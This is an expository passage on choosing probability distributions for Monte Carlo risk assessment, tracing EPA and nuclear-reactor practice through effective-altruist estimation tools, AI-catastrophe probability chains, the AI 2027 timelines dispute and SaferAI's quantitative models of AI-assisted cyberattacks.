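The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted Monte Carlo simulation later than nuclear analysts did. Its risk assessments had traditionally used a single value for each input. In simplified form, a person's exposure to a chemical is its concentration in soil, water or food, multiplied by how much of these the person takes in and averaged over time. These quantities vary between people and places, so a simulation needs a distribution for each.

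### The 1997 principles

The EPA accepted probabilistic methods in May 1997, provided that analysts had adequate data and credible assumptions. Its *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) advises analysts to begin with a simple calculation and find out which inputs have much effect on the result. Only those inputs need distributions, and the rest can stay as fixed values if the analyst explains why.

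For each important input, the analyst should ask whether the quantity has natural limits, whether its distribution is skewed, and whether some mechanism would produce a particular shape. For example, the EPA said a lognormal makes sense for a product of many random quantities, an exponential for the time between events that happen at a constant rate, and a gamma for a sum of exponential quantities. It rejected the lognormal for the fraction of a chemical that the body absorbs, which, like a demand failure probability, can't exceed 1.

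The EPA advised analysts with little data to choose the widest family of curves consistent with what they know, and to test whether other shapes change the conclusions. For rough screening, it allowed simple shapes such as the uniform, log-uniform and triangular, although it noted that using them without data was controversial. It also stated that the range of a model's output generally depends more on the ranges of the inputs than on their shapes.

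That rule is reasonable for quantities like body weight, but poor for inputs that span several powers of ten. If a quantity lies between 1 and 3, a uniform distribution has a mean of 2 and a log-uniform has a mean of 1.8. If it lies between 0.0001 and 1, the means are 0.5 and 0.11, so the choice of distribution changes the mean by a factor of nearly five.

The EPA also allowed distributions based on expert judgment, but analysts had to label them clearly so that readers would not mistake them for measurements. It told analysts to run more simulations than they thought necessary, and to repeat them with different random numbers to see whether the tails of the result were stable. If the tails were unstable, analysts should consider how much anyone knew about the tails of the inputs.

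### Do the data describe the right people?

In April 1998, the EPA brought 21 specialists to New York for two days to discuss problems that the principles had left open. The EPA's *Report of the Workshop on Selecting Input Distributions For Probabilistic Assessments* (1999) records the discussion but is not official guidance. Much of the meeting concerned "representativeness," or how well the available data describe the people whose risk the analyst is estimating.

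An EPA paper written for the meeting called these people the population of concern. Analysts often have data only on a surrogate population, which may differ from it in its members, its location or the period the data cover. The paper offered four checklists for comparing the two. Most of the experts found the checklists useful, but they wanted a flowchart that accounted for the assessment's purpose.

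The experts agreed that almost no data set is perfectly representative, and many preferred to ask whether the data were adequate for the decision. Data can be adequate for one part of a distribution but not another. For example, measurements of how much soil children swallow might be good enough to estimate the average but not the amount swallowed by the most exposed children.

Analysts can correct for some differences by weighting. Suppose adults in a survey drink an average of 1.4 liters of tap water a day and children 0.6, and a quarter of the people surveyed are children. The survey average is 1.2 liters. If half the people near a polluted site are children, the right average is 1.0 liters. Reweighting the group averages doesn't give percentiles, which require the individual records, with each child's record counted twice and each adult's as two-thirds of a record.

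Time is harder to correct for. Many surveys measure one day, while the risk of cancer depends on years of exposure. A person who drinks a lot on Monday may drink little on Tuesday, so yearly averages vary less between people than daily amounts do. The EPA's paper describes a model by Wallace, Duan and Ziegenfus that treats both as lognormal. If L is the variance of the logarithm that comes from lasting differences between people, and S is the variance from day-to-day changes, then the variance for an average over M days is:

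V = L + ln(1 + (exp(S) − 1)/M)

With L = 0.25 and S = 1, the error factor is 6.3 for a one-day survey and 2.3 for a yearly average. The 95th percentile falls from 3.4 times the mean to 2.0 times. Using the daily distribution for lifetime exposure would therefore greatly exaggerate the differences between people. The model isn't strictly consistent, because an average of lognormal quantities is not itself lognormal, but the paper described it as a possible approximation. The model also assumes that conditions outside the survey period resemble those within it.

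The experts disagreed about which way to adjust when they were unsure. Some wanted to err toward overstating the risk to protect public health. Others answered that exaggerating one risk can draw money and attention away from another. Most eventually agreed that analysts should aim for accuracy and leave any safety margin to the decision makers.

### Raw data or a fitted curve?

The workshop also discussed whether a simulation should draw from the measurements or from a curve fitted to them. The first option, the empirical distribution, gives each of n measurements a probability of 1/n. It requires no assumption about the distribution's shape, but it can't produce values outside the measured range.

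The EPA's second paper compares the two methods using 90 measurements of how often the air in a room is replaced:

| Air changes per hour | Mean | Median | 90th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 0.68 | 0.60 | 1.24 | 1.36 |
| Draws from the measurements | 0.68 | 0.62 | 1.24 | 1.38 |
| Fitted Weibull curve | 0.68 | 0.57 | 1.36 | 1.65 |

Both methods reproduce the mean, but the Weibull curve is about 20 percent too high at the 95th percentile. This shows only that the empirical distribution matches its own sample. If someone measured another 90 rooms, there would be a 50 percent chance that at least one exceeded the previous maximum. If they measured another 910 instead, the chance would be 91 percent.

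Large samples can also miss the tail. One expert who commented on the paper pointed out that a sample of 100 has a 37 percent chance of containing no value above the true 99th percentile. It takes about 300 measurements to be 95 percent sure of seeing at least one such value.

The experts generally agreed that the choice between raw data and a fitted curve was a matter of preference and that the EPA should not make a rigid rule. Some would use the raw data if they had a large sample, such as 12,000 points, or no theoretical reason to expect a particular curve. Others preferred a fitted curve because it is compact and extends beyond the measurements. One thought a curve would be easier to defend in court, but the group did not agree on this.

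The experts argued most about the tails. One claimed that "when we go beyond the data, we know nothing." Another replied that analysts can get an idea of the tail's shape from similar quantities with better data. Most of the group supported some kind of extrapolation. They also noted that an analyst doesn't always need the tails of every input, because a combination of moderately high inputs can produce an extreme result.

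Christopher Frey, who chaired the workshop, used nine measurements of the concentration of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, to show how little a small sample reveals about the tails. He fitted a lognormal to them, drew 2,000 artificial samples of nine from it, and fitted a new lognormal to each. The fitted curves differed most in the tails. A normal curve gave less uncertainty at the high end, but it predicted negative concentrations.

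The workshop report adds that the uncertainty ranges of a lognormal and a gamma usually overlap at high percentiles, so an apparent difference in how well they fit the tail may not be statistically significant. The choice between them can still matter, because the data may be unable to distinguish two curves that imply different risks. One expert described a case in which fitting different distributions to the same soil ingestion data changed the cleanup target by a factor of two to three.

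Many analysts cut off the top of a fitted curve to exclude impossible values, such as a body weight of 1,500 pounds. Most of the experts considered this a last resort, because needing to do it suggests that the analyst chose the wrong curve. One called the issue "nitpicking." The cut does make little difference to a narrow distribution, but cutting off a lognormal at its 95th percentile lowers its mean by 87 percent if the error factor is 100.

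### Testing the fit

Analysts often use a goodness-of-fit test to decide whether a curve describes their data. The test measures the gap between the two and rejects the curve if a gap that large is unlikely to arise by chance. In the 1997 principles, the EPA warned that these tests are better at rejecting bad curves than at identifying good ones. They accept almost any curve when there are few data points, and reject curves over differences too small to matter when there are many. The EPA also called it statistically incorrect to run many candidate curves through a computer, pick the one with the best score, and present it as having passed the test.

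The workshop's experts unanimously recommended plotting the data against the fitted curve. On a suitable plot, a perfect fit appears as a straight line, so the analyst can see where the curve fits poorly. A poor fit at the low end may not matter if the decision depends on the high end. In such cases, the experts were generally willing to accept a curve that failed a goodness-of-fit test, as long as the analyst explained why.

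The experts disagreed about how strictly to apply goodness-of-fit tests. One wanted analysts to set the rejection threshold before looking at the data, while others thought it should depend on the decision. Another feared that requiring a pass would discourage people from collecting data, because a curve passes more easily when there are few points. Lawrence Myers, an observer from the Research Triangle Institute, said he would rather defend a number than a graph in court, but one expert worried that people in a dispute would go on a "fishing expedition" for a test that gave the answer they wanted.

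The workshop's list of considerations also calls R² a poor way to judge fit. Wallius later used R² to judge how well lognormals fit repair times in the Finnish PRA. By the workshop's standard, the plots of those distributions would be better evidence of fit than their high R² values.

After the workshop, the EPA published guidance on probabilistic assessments for Superfund, its program for cleaning up contaminated sites, as Volume III, Part A of the program's risk assessment manual. Officials then had to decide whether the distributions in the assessments they received were good enough. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Developing and evaluating distributions for probabilistic human exposure assessments* proposed a common procedure for this review and considered when analysts could use a standard distribution. Its examples included body weight and length of exposure. It concluded that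 the short-term data on water intake needed more study before anyone could recommend a distribution.

### A review for the LaSalle reactor

Ten years before the workshop, the NRC had paid for a similar review of methods for nuclear plants. The resulting Sandia National Laboratories report, *Approaches to Uncertainty Analysis in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Bohn, Wheeler and Parry, 1988), recommended methods for a PRA of the LaSalle plant in Illinois.

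The EPA and the NRC advised analysts to choose each input distribution according to the evidence. If a plant had plenty of its own data, the analyst should start from a prior that adds almost no information. If it had only a few records, the analyst should use them to update a generic distribution. The agencies reserved expert judgment for cases with little or no data.

Bohn and colleagues observed that analysts used lognormal priors more often than conjugate ones. Bohn and colleagues thought conjugate priors were worth using only when the data justified their shape. They considered numerical integration with a lognormal easy, and saw no need to give up accuracy for the simple algebra that later attracted the NRC to gamma and beta distributions. However, their review supported the lognormal mostly by reporting that analysts had found it useful, and it included no test of the lognormal against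 failure data.

The review also described Maximus/Bounding, a method that assumes no shape for the inputs' distributions. The analyst calculates ordinary confidence intervals for measured inputs from their failure counts. For judged inputs, the analyst picks a low, a middle and a high value and repeats the calculation with each.

A simplified example is a system that fails if either a valve or an operator fails. The valve has failed 10 times in 1,000 tests, which gives a 90 percent confidence interval of about 0.005 to 0.017. Engineers judge the operator's error probability to be 0.005, with a low value of 0.001 and a high value of 0.03. Adding the two gives these ranges:

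| Source of uncertainty | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Valve data only | 0.010 | 0.022 |
| Judgment about the operator only | 0.011 | 0.040 |
| Both | 0.006 | 0.047 |

The table shows that most of the uncertainty comes from judgment, which a single error factor for the system would hide. In an earlier comparison on a typical PRA model, the bounding method gave wider ranges than Monte Carlo simulation with assumed distributions, but the upper ends agreed reasonably well. The bounding method's main drawbacks were that analysts had to redraw their fault trees in another format and that no one had proved its rules for backup components.

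Chebyshev's inequality also gives a range without assuming the distribution's shape. For any distribution with a finite variance, at least 1 − 1/k² of the probability lies within k standard deviations of the mean. A range that is sure to contain 90 percent therefore extends 3.2 standard deviations each way. For the running diesel, the mean is 0.008 failures per hour and the lognormal's standard deviation is about 0.02, so the upper end is 0.07 per hour, compared with 0.03 for the lognormal's 95th percentile. The lower end is useless because it is negative, and a failure rate can't be. Bohn and colleagues called such ranges very conservative.

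They recommended Latin hypercube sampling for LaSalle, partly because it accepts any input distribution and works directly with the output of fault-tree programs. But it doesn't solve the sampling problem that arises when three components share a failure rate with an error factor of 10. Extremely rare values of that rate account for half of the joint failure probability, and a Latin hypercube sample of 10,000 draws has only a 13 percent chance of including one, about the same as a simple random sample.

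Analysts can also use the method when they are unsure which model is right. If they give one model of a pump seal failure a 10 percent chance of being correct and a second model a 90 percent chance, the program uses the first in a tenth of its draws. In such cases, the EPA usually advised running plausible alternatives separately and comparing the results. Weighting the models gives one overall answer, but the weights are judgments, and Bohn and colleagues acknowledged that some people find that unacceptable.

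### People's habits and failure rates

EPA and reactor analysts gave different advice mainly because their distributions describe different things. Most of the EPA's exposure inputs describe measured variation. For example, people drink different amounts of water, and an analyst can survey them and plot the results. With more data, the analyst can describe that variation more accurately but cannot reduce it.

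A distribution for a reactor's failure rate mostly describes ignorance about one number. According to Bohn and colleagues, even the simplest component records contain no measurements of the failure rate, only counts of failures and estimates of operating time. The EPA's experts recommended plotting the data against the distribution's curve, but a reactor analyst with one failure on record can't do that.

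The 95th percentile therefore means the exposure of a real, highly exposed person in an EPA assessment, but in a PRA of a single plant it means a value that is probably higher than the true failure rate.

The EPA asked analysts to keep variability and uncertainty separate, which they can do with two nested simulations. The outer simulation draws possible values for uncertain quantities, such as the average concentration of a chemical at a site. For each draw, the inner one simulates many people. An analyst might find that the most exposed 5 percent of people receive at least 10 units, with a range from 4 to 25 because the concentration is uncertain. PRAs similarly separate chance failures from uncertainty about failure rates.

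The division between the fields is not complete, because generic reactor distributions include real differences between plants and the EPA's inputs include a lot of ignorance. Emran Dawoud, a risk assessor at Oak Ridge National Laboratory who observed the workshop, said that analysts were fitting lognormals to only a few samples of pollution at a site and leaving out the resulting uncertainty. Another observer, Ed Garvey of TAMS Consultants, asked whether differences of a factor of two or three in people's habits were worth studying when the amount of pollution or its toxicity could be uncertain by orders of magnitude. An EPA panelist replied that the agency had made a policy choice to start with exposure. The EPA's advice is therefore most useful for inputs that people can measure, which may not be the ones that contribute most of the uncertainty.

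### Bounds instead of a curve

Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya argue in *Whereof one cannot speak* that analysts who lack data fill the gap with assumptions they can't justify, which makes the result look more precise than it is. They propose calculating with bounds that contain every distribution consistent with what the analyst knows, instead of choosing one.

Suppose that an analyst knows only that the average demand failure probability across many plants is 0.03. At most 10 percent of the plants can then have a probability of 0.3 or higher, because 10 percent at exactly 0.3 and the rest at zero already average 0.03. A lognormal with the same mean and an error factor of 3 would put less than 0.01 percent of plants in that range, but only because of its assumed shape and width.

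The same reasoning applies to the Reactor Safety Study's range for a diesel failing to start. If the analyst knows only that the 5th percentile is 0.01 and the 95th is 0.1, the mean could be anywhere from 0.014 to 0.14. Knowing that the median is 0.03 narrows this to between 0.024 and 0.11. Assuming a lognormal distribution fixes the mean at 0.040.

A computer can add or multiply quantities whose distributions are known only within bounds. If the input bounds contain the true distributions and the model is correct, the bounds on the result must contain the true answer. The method also works without assuming that the inputs are independent. Ferson and colleagues tested it on a sum of four quantities, assuming different amounts of knowledge about each. For one they had only a minimum, a maximum and a most likely value, and for another only six data points. The bounds put the mean of the sum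 between 1.4 and 2.3, which they considered surprisingly precise given how little they had assumed. However, the bounds allowed much higher probabilities of extreme values than a calculation with specific curves did.

The method works less well for reactor failure rates because it needs a finite upper limit for each input, and a failure rate per hour has no natural one. For the running diesel, an analyst who knows only the 5th and 95th percentiles can't put any upper limit on the mean, because the top 5 percent of the distribution could lie anywhere above 0.03. The bounds also don't show which values inside them are more likely, and the version Ferson and colleagues described could not use partial information about correlations.

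Analysts who want a single answer often choose the distribution with the greatest entropy given what they know, as Atwood did in deriving a prior for failure rates. If they know only a minimum and a maximum, this is the uniform distribution. According to Ferson and colleagues, supporters of this approach claim only that the distribution best represents a person's ignorance, not that the real quantity varies this way. Ferson and colleagues agree that it is the best single distribution for this, but argue that no single distribution can fully express ignorance.

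The maximum-entropy distribution also depends on whether the scale is linear or logarithmic. If a failure rate lies between 0.0003 and 0.03 per hour, a uniform distribution gives a 91 percent chance that it is above 0.003. A distribution that is uniform in the logarithm of the rate gives 50 percent. Someone who knows only the two limits has no reason to prefer either scale, and the two choices lead to very different risk estimates.

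Regulators also have practical reasons to want a single answer. One commenter on the EPA's papers argued that an agency comparing thousands of Superfund sites needs a standard method, because experts' judgments differ and the results would otherwise not be comparable. A regulator who wants the expected number of accidents needs a mean, and bounds may be too wide to show whether a plant meets a safety target.

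Ferson and colleagues suggest that even people who want one answer can use bounds to check it. For the diesel failing to start, the highest possible mean failure probability is 0.14, so any distribution shape would meet a rule requiring a mean below 0.2. The lognormal would also meet a rule requiring a mean below 0.05, but only because of its shape.

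## How do AI and effective-altruist risk models use lognormal intervals?

Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, often need numbers that nobody has measured, such as the lives a grant will save or the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Many enter a low and a high value into a program that fits a probability distribution to them. If the distribution is lognormal and the values are its 5th and 95th percentiles, they have specified a median and an error factor, as the Reactor Safety Study's analysts did for pumps and valves.

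SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published nine detailed models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in 2025, and none of them uses a lognormal.

### Typing "1 to 100"

Guesstimate is an online spreadsheet whose cells can hold uncertain numbers. According to Guesstimate's *Input Types*, a user can enter a range as two numbers with "to" between them, and the program can convert it into a normal, lognormal or uniform curve. The normal curve is for ranges where values near the middle are more likely than values near the edges. For proportions, Guesstimate offers a beta curve.

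Squiggle is a small programming language for the same kind of estimate. In an older version of its documentation, "to" between two numbers creates a lognormal with a 90 percent chance of falling between them. Later versions can use a normal distribution instead for ranges such as "−5 to 20", because a lognormal is never negative.

The choice of curve matters when the range is wide. For "1 to 100," the two curves give:

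| | Lognormal | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10 | 50.5 |
| Mean | 27 | 50.5 |
| 99th percentile | 260 | 120 |
| Chance of a negative value | 0 | 5% |

For "9 to 11," both means are within half a percent of 10, so the choice makes almost no difference.

Vivarium Research's *Statistics Distributions of Uncertainty*, a guide for people who build health simulations, recommends considering a lognormal for positive quantities with no upper limit, such as disease rates. If a published study gives a central value as well as a range, a lognormal is reasonable, according to the guide, when the central value is close to the geometric mean of the two ends. For a range of 1 to 100, the geometric mean is 10, so an analyst whose best guess is 40 needs a different distribution. An analyst who enters only the two ends may not notice that the program has set the median at 10.

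Because the lognormal has no upper limit, if a user types "0.1 to 0.9" for a probability, 3.6 percent of the fitted curve lies above 1. Guesstimate's *Distributions* recommends a beta distribution for proportions and percentages.

The range a user enters may also be too narrow, as experts' ranges often are. If "1 to 100" covers only the middle half of the user's probability, the lognormal still has a median of 10, but its mean is about 3,400 instead of 27.

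Some users start from several published figures instead of a range. A commenter on *Making better estimates with scarce information* suggested fitting a lognormal whose interval matches the spread of the figures, or mixing several distributions. The first method resembles what the Reactor Safety Study's analysts did with their plotted points. The user still has to decide what percentage of the distribution the spread covers. If four independent figures come from the same distribution, the range from lowest to highest covers 60 percent of it on average, not 90. If that range extends a factor of 3 on each side of its middle, treating it as a 60 percent interval gives an error factor of about 8.6.

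A nuclear analyst uses the lognormal as a prior and updates it with a plant's failure records. *Squiggle early access*, the language's announcement, states that Squiggle does not support Bayesian inference. *What is estimational programming* distinguishes tools for updating beliefs from tools like Squiggle for writing them down. A range typed into Squiggle therefore stays the same until the user changes it.

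Guesstimate draws 5,000 random samples per input. For a lognormal with an error factor of 100, the displayed average therefore has a standard error of about 70 percent of the true mean.

### The cost of saving a life

*Making better estimates with scarce information* uses Squiggle to estimate the fuel cost of a car trip from two typed ranges, one for the cost per mile and one for the distance. The mean cost is $49.18, which equals the product of the two ranges' means, so someone who wants only the average doesn't need the full distributions. Multiplying the means gives the wrong average when the two quantities are correlated, for example if longer trips include more highway driving and so use less fuel per mile.

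Division is different, and estimates of a charity's cost-effectiveness usually involve division. Suppose that a health program costs 100,000 dollars. A grantmaker thinks it will reach 2,000 to 50,000 people and will reduce each person's chance of dying by 0.00001 to 0.001. If both ranges are lognormal 90 percent intervals and independent, the median number of lives saved is 1, the mean is 4.3 and the interval runs from 0.06 to 17. The grantmaker can then report the cost per life in three ways:

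| Method | Dollars per life saved |
|---|---|
| Cost divided by the mean number of lives | 23,000 |
| Median of cost divided by lives | 100,000 |
| Mean of cost divided by lives | 430,000 |

A grantmaker who funds 1,000 independent programs like this one will spend 100 million dollars and save about 4,300 lives. That is about 23,000 dollars per life, which is the right figure for comparing the program with other uses of the money. The mean of the cost-per-life ratio is much higher because it gives great weight to cases where the program saves almost nobody. A model that divides one typed range by another and reports the mean will therefore make an uncertain program look far worse than it is.

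The figure of 23,000 still depends on the lognormal curves. The grantmaker's median is one life saved, and more than three quarters of the expected benefit comes from the upper tails they add.

### Multiplying uncertain probabilities

Bates, who posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as Froolow, entered *'Dissolving' AI Risk* in the philanthropic Future Fund's 2022 essay contest on the risks of advanced AI. The essay started from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's chain of conditional probabilities, in which AI causes a catastrophe only if every step happens. Bates's best estimate of the risk from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks) was about 1.6 percent.

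Bates argued that means are misleading when the probabilities in such a chain are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Bates's preferred result was that the true risk is more likely than not below 3 percent, which Bates acknowledged was a radical claim for a contest that had used a range of 7 to 35 percent.

A simple example shows how such a result arises. Suppose that a catastrophe requires four steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 20 or 80 percent, independently of the others. The risk is below 3 percent in 11 of the 16 equally likely combinations, and the median is 2.6 percent. But the mean is 6.25 percent, because the risk is 10 percent in four combinations and 41 percent in one.

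The mean is the probability that someone who doesn't know which combination is real should assign to a catastrophe. The median is useful for deciding what to investigate. If most of the danger lies in a few possible cases, it is valuable to find out whether one of them is real, and Bates recommended that funders spend more on such research.

The example also assumes that the four probabilities are independent. If the same factors make every step likely or unlikely, the probabilities are either all 20 percent or all 80 percent. The mean risk then more than triples, to 21 percent, although each step's distribution is unchanged. The same effect occurs when two pumps share one uncertain failure rate.

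Commenters on *Dissolving AI Risk* disagreed about which kind of average to use. An employee of the FTX Foundation asked whether any meaning of probability would justify taking a geometric mean of the odds over possible worlds. Another commenter considered it a good default for combining the forecasts of equally informed people, but noted exceptions and objections from the philosopher Toby Ord. If one forecaster gives 1 percent and another gives 50 percent, the ordinary average is 25.5 percent, while the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of about 9 percent.

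The arithmetic mean is the right way to average over possible worlds, and so to average the pipe-break panel's estimates if each expert was equally likely to be right. The geometric mean can make sense only if the two numbers are noisy estimates of the same underlying figure.

Other readers objected that Bates had treated the chain itself as certain, and they expected that allowing for other routes to catastrophe would raise the estimate. Bates agreed that the structure was uncertain but thought that a model with more branches could also lower the risk of the specific catastrophe in the contest. In a follow-up essay, Bates allowed catastrophe and the solution to the alignment problem to arrive in either order. This reduced the estimated risk by about a third, an effect that changing the input distributions alone would not have revealed.

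### The AI 2027 timelines forecast

A similar dispute arose over *AI 2027*, a story about rapid AI progress that the AI Futures team published in 2025 along with quantitative forecasts. The timelines forecast relied partly on AI systems' "time horizon", the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. Titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist, criticized the forecast in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

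Much of the criticism concerned an assumption that time horizons might grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. In a simple version, the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10 percent less than the last. The table compares this with a constant doubling time.

| Doublings needed | Increase in time horizon | Months, constant doubling time | Months, each doubling 10% shorter |
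|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 times | 60 | 39 |
| 15 | 33,000 times | 90 | 48 |
| 20 | 1,000,000 times | 120 | 53 |
| Any number | Unlimited | No limit | Under 60 |

Suppose a forecaster is unsure whether AI's time horizon needs 10 or 20 more doublings. That range spans a factor of about 1,000, equivalent to an error factor of 32. It moves the forecast date by five years with constant growth, but by only 14 months with the accelerating curve. The shape of the growth curve can matter far more than the width of an input range, so a wide lognormal on the required time horizon would make the forecast look more cautious than it is.

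In *The practical value of flawed models*, another modeler reported setting the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when running the code, because the assumption seemed suspicious. One reader of the critique was struck that some inputs with a large effect on the result had no error bars.

Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, released an updated model in June 2025. titotal thought it addressed some of the objections but not most. The forecasters replied that theirs was still the "least bad" timelines model available, and that publishing an imperfect one showed readers where the estimates came from and let others improve on it. titotal thought a model needed strong conceptual support or a good match with existing data before anyone based decisions on it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, welcomed the critique but thought titotal sometimes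 demanded too close a match with past data.

Publication worked as the forecasters hoped, because outsiders could run the code and find the assumption that mattered. But the exchange was not evidence that the forecast was accurate.

### SaferAI's equation for cyberattacks

SaferAI's models include much more expert evidence. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the general method, which estimates the yearly damage from one kind of attack as:

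damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The researchers broke each attack into steps, such as gaining access to a network and then moving between its computers. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so the program multiplies the steps' probabilities, each conditional on the step before. If any one of several techniques is enough for a step, the program combines them with an OR gate, as in a fault tree.

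For each scenario, the researchers first estimated the risk without AI from incident reports, official statistics and a specialist's judgment. They then estimated how access to AI would change each number. To connect AI capabilities with these numbers, they used two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition tasks, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked, in effect, what a criminal group could do with an AI system that could solve tasks up to a certain level.

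The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The nine worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. In each of two rounds, each specialist had to estimate ten numbers at five levels of AI capability, or about 50 values. Between rounds, they discussed their reasons in an online workshop run by experienced forecasters.

For each estimate, the specialists gave the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence, between 50 and 100 percent, that the true value lay in their range. This is more careful than typing two numbers into Squiggle, because the specialists chose the percentage themselves. A specialist who is 70 percent confident has given roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles. If that range extends a factor of 3 on each side of its middle, a lognormal fitted to it has an error factor of 5.7,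 compared with 3 if the range were treated as a 90 percent interval.

The ranges may still be too narrow. Murray and colleagues checked whether the specialists furthest from the group's average also gave the widest ranges, as one might expect of people who took each other's views seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between specialists and averaged 0.38. This measures only consistency with the group, because nobody knew the true values. One specialist's estimate for attacks with AI was a third of the figure for attacks without it, perhaps because they had overlooked that figure.

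### Betas instead of lognormals

In SaferAI's models, every probability has a beta distribution. Quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, have a PERT distribution. This is a beta distribution stretched to run between a minimum and a maximum instead of between 0 and 1. If *a* is the minimum, *m* the mode and *b* the maximum, its mean is:

mean = (a + 4m + b)/6

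The program uses the specialist's best guess as the mode because research on expert judgment suggests that people tend to report the most likely value. It then adjusts *a* and *b* to fit the curve as closely as possible to the stated range.

Murray and colleagues mention that gamma or lognormal distributions could describe costs, but the first version of their method uses only beta distributions, to keep it simple. They also chose the beta because it is bounded, which rules out impossible values, can skew in either direction, and is the conjugate prior for a probability.

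The argument about bounds is strong for probabilities but weak for quantities. The number of attackers, for example, has no known maximum, so the computer has to estimate one from the expert's range. The argument about conjugate priors is weak for both, because these models sample from their distributions without updating them on counts of successes and failures.

PERT curves also can't describe very uncertain quantities well. If the minimum is zero or higher, the 95th percentile is at most about 3.5 times the median, and the mean is at most 1.3 times the median. For a lognormal with an error factor of 10, the 95th percentile is 10 times the median and the mean is 2.7 times the median.

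Suppose a specialist's best guess for the number of attacks is 10, with a range of 1 to 100. A lognormal fitted to the two ends of the range has a median of 10 and a mean of 27. A PERT curve that peaks at 10 and has its 95th percentile at 100 has a median of about 33 and a mean of about 40. Its maximum is about 200, which the lognormal exceeds 1.6 percent of the time. The PERT curve gives a higher average here but rules out the extreme cases, so neither curve is more cautious in every respect.

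Part of the difference comes from the meaning of "best guess." The lognormal treats 10 as the median, with equal probability above and below it. The PERT curve treats 10 as the most likely value, with most of the probability above it. Asking for the value that is equally likely to be too high or too low would settle which is right.

Most of the heavy tails in SaferAI's results must come from disagreement between specialists. In each run, the program picks one specialist at random and draws every number from that person's curves. If eight specialists expect about 1,000 attackers and the ninth expects 100,000, the median is about 1,000 but the mean is about 12,000. In the ransomware scenario, the specialists' estimates produced a mean total damage higher than three quarters of the simulated outcomes.

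Drawing all the numbers from one specialist also preserves some of the correlation between those numbers, as a PRA does by drawing one failure rate for a group of identical pumps.

The specialists' estimates of quantities varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. For quantities, the disagreement also grew as the AI system in the question became more capable. Murray and colleagues suggest that the wider spread for quantities partly reflects real uncertainty, but might also arise because a probability can't exceed 1.

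### When a narrower range lowers the risk

Asking people for thousands of estimates is expensive, so for all nine scenarios the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different cybersecurity experts. One human specialist reviewed its answers for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, where the researchers could compare its estimates with those of human specialists, its probabilities were within 6 percent of theirs on average. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower, and it predicted a much smaller increase in total damage.

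In the nine models, the best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage in seven scenarios and reduced it in two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the reductions partly to the language model's reasoning that AI tools would slow these attackers down or mislead them. The other cause was that some ranges for attacks without AI were wide and very skewed, and the language model often replaced them with narrower, more symmetric ones, which lowered the mean.

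This effect can be large under the PERT formula. Suppose the curve for attacks without AI has a minimum of 1, a mode of 10 and a maximum of 200, which gives a mean of about 40. With AI, the minimum, mode and maximum are 5, 12 and 25, which gives a mean of 13. The best guess has risen by 20 percent, but the mean has fallen by two thirds. A reader who saw only the means would conclude that AI had made the attackers much less dangerous, when the main change was that the estimator had become less uncertain.

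Lognormals have the same problem. If the median stays fixed and the error factor falls from 10 to 3, the mean falls by about half. Comparing risk with and without AI therefore requires setting both ranges with equal care, ideally using the same people. Murray and colleagues don't yet recommend using their exact numbers for decisions, and they present the results as a starting point for criticism.

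Another limitation is that Murray and colleagues asked for ranges describing uncertainty about the average value of each quantity, not how much it varies between attacks. If most attacks cost a company 100,000 dollars and one in a thousand costs a billion, the average is about 1.1 million. Specialists who have never seen such an expensive attack may put the average near 100,000 and give a narrow range around it. The researchers expect their method to underestimate risks like this and recommend modeling them separately.

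### Risks without incident records

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies SaferAI's approach to biological weapons. The proposal divides an attack into stages, gives each stage a distribution for how much AI would help, and multiplies the stages in a Monte Carlo simulation. Cybersecurity has decades of breach reports, but other AI risks, including biological weapons, have few records, so expert judgment would supply most of the estimates. The expert panel would need people who understand biological weapons and biodefense as well as people who can interpret AI benchmarks.

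In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) use broad bands instead of probability curves. Assessors place the likelihood and severity of each harm in bands that span orders of magnitude. Wisakanto and colleagues consider this more honest than giving precise probabilities for events with no precedent, and compare it with probability bounds analysis, which Ferson and colleagues proposed.

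Bands are easier to defend than lognormals, but they widen quickly when multiplied. If a harm requires three steps, each with a probability between 1 and 10 percent, the probability of the harm lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. If the three probabilities instead had independent lognormal distributions with those ranges as 90 percent intervals, the top of the product's 90 percent interval would be only 54 times the bottom, rather than 1,000 times. This narrower interval depends on assuming that the three errors are unrelated.

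Most current AI risk models treat their inputs as independent, which *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, identifies as a common weakness. An AI system that is good at writing malware, for example, is probably also good at hiding it. Modeling these dependencies is hard because five inputs have 10 pairs and ten inputs have 45, and each pair may need its own estimate.

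Jackson and colleagues also point out that many models cover only a few selected scenarios, so their totals may be lower bounds on the risk. A lower bound can help a company decide which defense to build first, but it can't show that a system is safe enough to release.

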